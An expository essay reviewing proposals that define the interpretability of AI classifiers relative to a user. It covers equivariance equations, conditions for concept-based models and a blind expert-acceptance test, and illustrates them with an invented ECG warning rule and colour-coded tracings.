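The Court of Justice requires an explanation that the person affected can understand, and the FDA wants health professionals to be able to review the basis of a program's advice. Neither has a procedure for checking whether a particular reader has understood. Three research proposals make the reader part of the test. Two are mathematical definitions that include a description of the user, and the third is an experiment in which a domain expert judges a classifier's work without knowing that a machine did it.

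### Two routes to one answer

Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, define interpretability as inference equivariance. A person translates the classifier's input into familiar terms and works out an answer. The classifier is interpretable to that person if the answer is the same as the classifier's own output, translated into the same terms:

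$$h(\tau_X(x)) = \tau_Y(m(x)) \quad \text{for every input } x$$

Here *x* is the input in the model's terms, *m* is the model and *m*(*x*) is its output. The translation *τ_X* turns inputs into terms the user knows, and *τ_Y* does the same for outputs. *h* is the user's own reasoning from translated input to answer. The 2025 paper uses one symbol for both translations. *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) uses two, as this section does.

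If the equation holds for only some inputs, the model is partially interpretable to that user. In principle, any function is interpretable to somebody, because one only has to find a suitable translation and way of reasoning. The definition therefore applies only to a model together with a user.

Checking every input is usually impossible. A black-and-white image of 10 by 10 pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ possible versions, or about 10³⁰, which is far too many to check. (Barbiero and colleagues write that this exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe, but physicists usually estimate that number at about 10⁸⁰.) Barbiero and colleagues propose checking a few named concepts instead. If the answer depends on only ten yes-or-no concepts, there are 1,024 combinations to check. This works only if the translation is sound, meaning that each word picks out the same objects for the user as for the model.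 For example, "rubrum" is a sound Latin translation of "red", but "unum", which means "one", is not.

### One heart rule, two readers

Suppose a program records an ECG at 500 samples a second, so that each sample lasts 2 ms. It counts *q*, the samples in the QT interval, and *r*, the samples between one heartbeat and the next. It gives a warning if:

$$q \geq 165 + \frac{r}{8}$$

This is an invented rule, though it comes close to the nomogram's limits at 94 and 47 beats a minute.

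*τ_X* doubles both counts to convert them to milliseconds, the unit a doctor uses, and *τ_Y* turns the warning into "at risk". The doctor's rule is that a patient is at risk if the QT interval is at least 330 ms plus an eighth of the time between beats. Doubling both sides of the program's rule gives the doctor's rule, so we know the equation holds for every possible tracing without checking a table.

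The designer colours each ECG tracing by the length of its QT interval: green below 410 ms, orange from 410 to 489 ms, and red at 490 ms or above. The patient learns that orange and red mean "at risk".

| Tracing | Time between beats | Limit | QT interval | Program and doctor | Colour | Patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 640 ms | 410 ms | 380 ms | Not at risk | Green | Not at risk |
| B | 640 ms | 410 ms | 430 ms | At risk | Orange | At risk |
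| C | 800 ms | 430 ms | 400 ms | Not at risk | Green | Not at risk |
| D | 1,000 ms | 455 ms | 440 ms | Not at risk | Orange | At risk (wrong) |
| E | 1,000 ms | 455 ms | 470 ms | At risk | Orange | At risk |
| F | 1,280 ms | 490 ms | 400 ms | Not at risk | Green | Not at risk |
| G | 1,280 ms | 490 ms | 430 ms | Not at risk | Orange | At risk (wrong) |
| H | 1,280 ms | 490 ms | 500 ms | At risk | Red | At risk |

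The patient makes two errors in eight. If only red meant "at risk", the patient would be right about D and G but miss B and E, which is still two errors. No other rule for the colours does better. B and G have the same QT interval and so the same colour, but the program gives them opposite verdicts. The errors come from the translation, which leaves out the heart rate, not from the patient's reasoning.

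The designer can fix this by shifting the colours with the heart rate, as the Manchester group did. Red now starts at the limit, orange covers the 40 ms below it, and anything shorter is green. "Red means at risk" is then correct for all eight tracings and any other. The program is now as interpretable to the patient as to the doctor, according to the definition. But the program compares the QT interval with the limit before the patient sees anything, and the patient only has to recognise red. The equation doesn't distinguish between a user who does the reasoning and a translation that does it for them.

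### A user with a vocabulary and limited time

Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, describe the user in more detail. In their theory, one states what a given kind of user needs, turns those needs into mathematical conditions, and builds a model that meets them. They work this through for a "bounded formal user", who has a fixed vocabulary, a way of deciding how far each word applies to an object, and limited time or computing power, and they set out three premises for this user.

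| Premise | Condition derived from it | How to build it in |
|---|---|---|
| User and model agree on what each concept means | A change that raises a concept for the user also raises it for the model | Learn the concept from pairs of examples that the user has ranked |
| The concepts settle the output | A change that leaves every concept the same also leaves the output the same | Compute the output from the concepts alone, as in a concept bottleneck |
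| The model combines concepts only in ways the user can reason through | The model stays within a family of functions suited to the user | Choose the family in advance, for example weighted sums |

The first condition concerns only the order of examples, so it doesn't matter that the doctor measures in milliseconds and the program in samples. The patient's original colours violate the second condition because B and G look the same but get different verdicts.

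For the third, Barbiero and colleagues describe a family of functions by a property that all its members share. A straight-line function of a concept *c*, for example, always equals the average of its values at equal distances on either side:

$$f(c) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(f(c+\delta) + f(c-\delta)\big)$$

The function *f*(*c*) = *c* passes, but *c*² fails because at *c* = 3 and *δ* = 1, the average of 4² = 16 and 2² = 4 is 10, not 3² = 9. A doctor who reasons only with linear functions could use the rule above, but not Bazett's formula, which contains a square root.

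Designers can penalise a model for breaking the conditions during training, or build the conditions into its structure. In the researchers' experiments, penalties worked only approximately, and only for data like the training data. Conditions built into the structure held for new data too.

Agreement on what a word means needs checking even when the word is as simple as "red". The researchers made increasingly red copies of a handwritten digit and had three vision-language models rank them by redness. Models of this kind are often used to label concepts automatically. The rankings differed widely from the true order and from each other. Two of the models also sometimes changed their answer when the same two images were swapped. For one of these two models, the researchers recovered the correct order without retraining by matching each image to the nearest of several examples already arranged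 by redness.

In a comparison of existing methods, Barbiero and colleagues mark logistic regression and decision trees as meeting none of the three conditions, because nothing in these models guarantees that their inputs match a user's concepts. That seems too harsh for the pneumonia tree, which uses only fever and age, inputs any paediatrician already understands. By the theory's own logic, whether a model meets the conditions should depend on its inputs and its user, not on the type of model.

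### Does the accuracy trade-off disappear?

The largest claim in *The Standard Interpretable Model* is that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is "an artefact of model design". The researchers add an unreadable part to the readable model, but train the readable part separately so that the addition can't change what the readable part learns.

In tests on small language models with 623 concepts, a model using the concepts alone had more than ten times the perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts real text) of an ordinary model. Adding the unreadable part closed most of this gap.

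But the full model's output then depends on more than the concepts, which violates the second premise. A user who follows the readable part can predict that part's answer and how changing a concept will shift the result, but can't always predict the final answer. The experiment shows that a fairly accurate model can contain a readable part, but not that the whole model is readable.

The third premise is also hard to meet. Steerling-8B, a language model with about 33,000 labelled concepts, relied almost entirely on about 500 of them for a given prediction. That is still far more than a person can reason through, and the model's predictions got worse when the researchers kept only 16.

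Barbiero and colleagues argue that user studies are needed only for choosing the premises and deciding how to present the model. Whether a model meets given premises is then a mathematical question. This division is sensible, but it depends heavily on describing the user correctly. The survey at JPMorgan Chase suggests that most AI practitioners can't reason through a logistic regression with two inputs without help, though a designer might well have assumed they could.

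### An expert who doesn't know about the machine

*A Human-Centric Assessment Framework for AI* (Saralajew, Shaker and colleagues, 2022) uses real people instead of a mathematical model of the user. Its procedure is based on the Turing test, in which a judge questions a computer and a person and tries to tell which is which, and on a later version for experts in one field. In the new procedure, the judge decides only whether a piece of work is acceptable.

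A lead expert picks a task, such as an ECG to classify. The organisers send it at random to a second expert or to the system. The lead expert receives the solution without knowing who produced it, or even that a machine is involved. They then accept or reject it according to written guidelines. After many tasks, the organisers compare two acceptance rates, *p_S* for the system and *p_E* for the second expert. If the lead expert accepts 36 of the system's 50 solutions and 45 of the second expert's 50, *p_S* is 0.72 and *p_E* is 0.90, so the system does worse. If *p_S* were well above *p_E*, the system's performance would count as superhuman.

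The secrecy keeps the lead expert from rating the system lower because it is a machine. It also requires the system to answer in a form that a human colleague could have used, which rules out explanations such as a list of unnamed numbers.

The first version measures accuracy as *p_S*/*p_E*, or 0.8 in this example. If the second expert's answers are the labels already on file and the lead expert accepts only those labels, *p_E* is 1 and the result is ordinary accuracy. A lead expert who judges each case afresh will also reject some of the labels on file, which shows how uncertain those labels are. That would be useful for EEG patterns, where two experts chose the same category only about half the time.

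The second version tests whether explanations help. The tasks are handwritten digits recoloured like the plates in a colour-blindness test. The lead experts have a slight red-green deficiency, so they can find the digit but need longer than the three seconds that are enough for people with normal vision. They may accept a solution only if they can see the predicted digit. In one round they get only the prediction, and in the next they also get a highlight showing where the digit is. If they accept more solutions within a short time limit in the second round, the highlight has helped. Highlights drawn by a person with normal vision serve as the standard for comparison.

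This design is clever because the lead experts need the explanation but can still check the answer without it. However, it measures usefulness rather than faithfulness. A program that outlined the digit would help them even if the network had relied on the background. Everyone would also see the plates without highlights first, so practice could explain part of any improvement. It would be better to vary the order. Saralajew and colleagues proposed this version but had not yet run it.

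The lead expert must be able to judge solutions to the tasks, even if that takes a long time, but doesn't have to be able to produce them. Almost anyone can judge how a digit was classified, but a patient can't judge how a heart rhythm was. For most medical classifiers, the procedure could therefore test what experts accept but not what patients understand.

### Does predicting by rote count?

A patient could memorise the verdicts on tracings A to H and predict all eight correctly. A ninth tracing would probably reveal this, but nothing would reveal it if the model were small enough. The pneumonia tree, for example, has only four combinations of answers, which a parent could memorise in a minute without knowing what they are for. The tree would then be completely interpretable to that parent under the 2025 equation. Sokol and Flach raised the same objection to simulatability.

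In their 2026 paper on symmetries, Barbiero and colleagues concede that being able to predict the output is "essential (but not enough)". They also require the model to have a structure the user can reason about. An appendix to *Foundations of Interpretable Models* suggests a more practical check: change one of the model's parameters and see whether the user can still predict its output. If the program's 165 became 175, the doctor would raise the limit by 20 ms and predict the output for every tracing correctly, but the patient with eight memorised answers would be wrong about E and H. This check would be easy to add to almost any user study.

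Satisfying the equation still doesn't establish that the user knows everything they need to know about the model, because both sides concern the model's answers, not what happens to the patient. A doctor who correctly predicts that the pneumonia model will give asthmatic patients a lower risk satisfies the equation, even without knowing about the intensive care that explains the lower risk. To know where a rule fails, the user has to compare it with what is true. The expert procedure of Saralajew and colleagues includes such a comparison, because the lead expert can reject a wrong answer.

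### Who chooses the translation?

A designer can change the test's result by changing the translation. If *τ_Y* turned both of the heart program's verdicts into "ask your doctor", the patient would predict every output correctly and learn nothing. The soundness condition excludes this translation because "ask your doctor" covers all eight tracings, while "at risk" covers only three.

More reasonable choices of translation also affect the result. The AI practitioners at JPMorgan Chase could mostly say whether a logistic regression's output would rise or fall, but not by how much. The model would count as largely interpretable to them if the translation were into "up" and "down", but not if it were into sizes. The same equation can therefore cover both an intuition and a full picture, provided that whoever reports the result also reports the translation.

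Sometimes several translations pass the test but only one is right. Barbiero and colleagues give an example in which the words for "zero" and "one" are swapped and the predictions still agree. Similarly, a medical program might warn if either sodium or potassium is abnormal. If the designer swapped the two labels, a doctor would still predict every warning correctly but might treat the wrong problem. Comparing outputs can't detect the swap, so somebody has to check the labels against examples whose meaning is already known.

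Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023), in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, describe a way for users to name a model's internal quantities themselves. They imagine giving the user a knob for each familiar concept and a display of the quantities. The user turns one knob, sees which quantity changes, and gives it that concept's name. For this to work, each quantity should respond to only one knob, and should either keep rising or keep falling as the user turns that knob in one direction.

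Someone who tried this on the repaired colours would find that lengthening the QT interval moves the colour towards red, but so does speeding up the heart, because the limit for the QT interval falls as heart rate rises. "Long QT interval" is therefore the wrong name for red, and "late for this heart rate" is a better one.

In practice the designer usually chooses the translation, often from labels that other people made for another purpose. Marconato and colleagues point out that a given user may not mean the same thing by those words, and that a doctor may need the term "intraepithelial" while a patient finds it meaningless. They require only an approximate match, and only for the concepts that appear in the explanations, since people often communicate well enough without perfect agreement. That makes it realistic to try out the words with a few patients and doctors before the designer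 settles on them.

### A user who learns

All the mathematical versions treat the user's reasoning as fixed, but people learn by using a system. Barbiero, Marra and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Neural Interpretable Reasoning* with Donald Duck, who has lost the manual for his thermostat. He turns its wheel to position 6, the display drops to 1, and he is too hot. At position 4, the display shows 2 and he is comfortable. He concludes that turning the wheel up warms the room and lowers the number on the display. He can now predict the effect of some settings but perhaps not others, so the thermostat is interpretable to him only locally.

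The definition can describe such a learner only as a series of users, each tested at one moment. The same is true of the ways of reasoning that the third premise allows. Barbiero and colleagues compare a student who can only add up weighted inputs with a researcher who can also use functions with a bend in them. Their example model is likely to answer yes when exactly one of two inputs is present. The student can't represent this, because if each input alone pushes the total up, both together push it up further. The researcher can subtract something when both are present. The model is therefore interpretable to the researcher and not to the student, though an hour's teaching might make it interpretable to the student too.

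Testing users before and after practice would show how much they have learned, and their errors can show whether more practice is worthwhile. With the original colours, training would not help the patient tell B from G, because they look identical. She would need more information, such as her heart rate. If she had the heart rate and still got G wrong, the designer could try teaching her that the limit is higher when the heart beats slowly.
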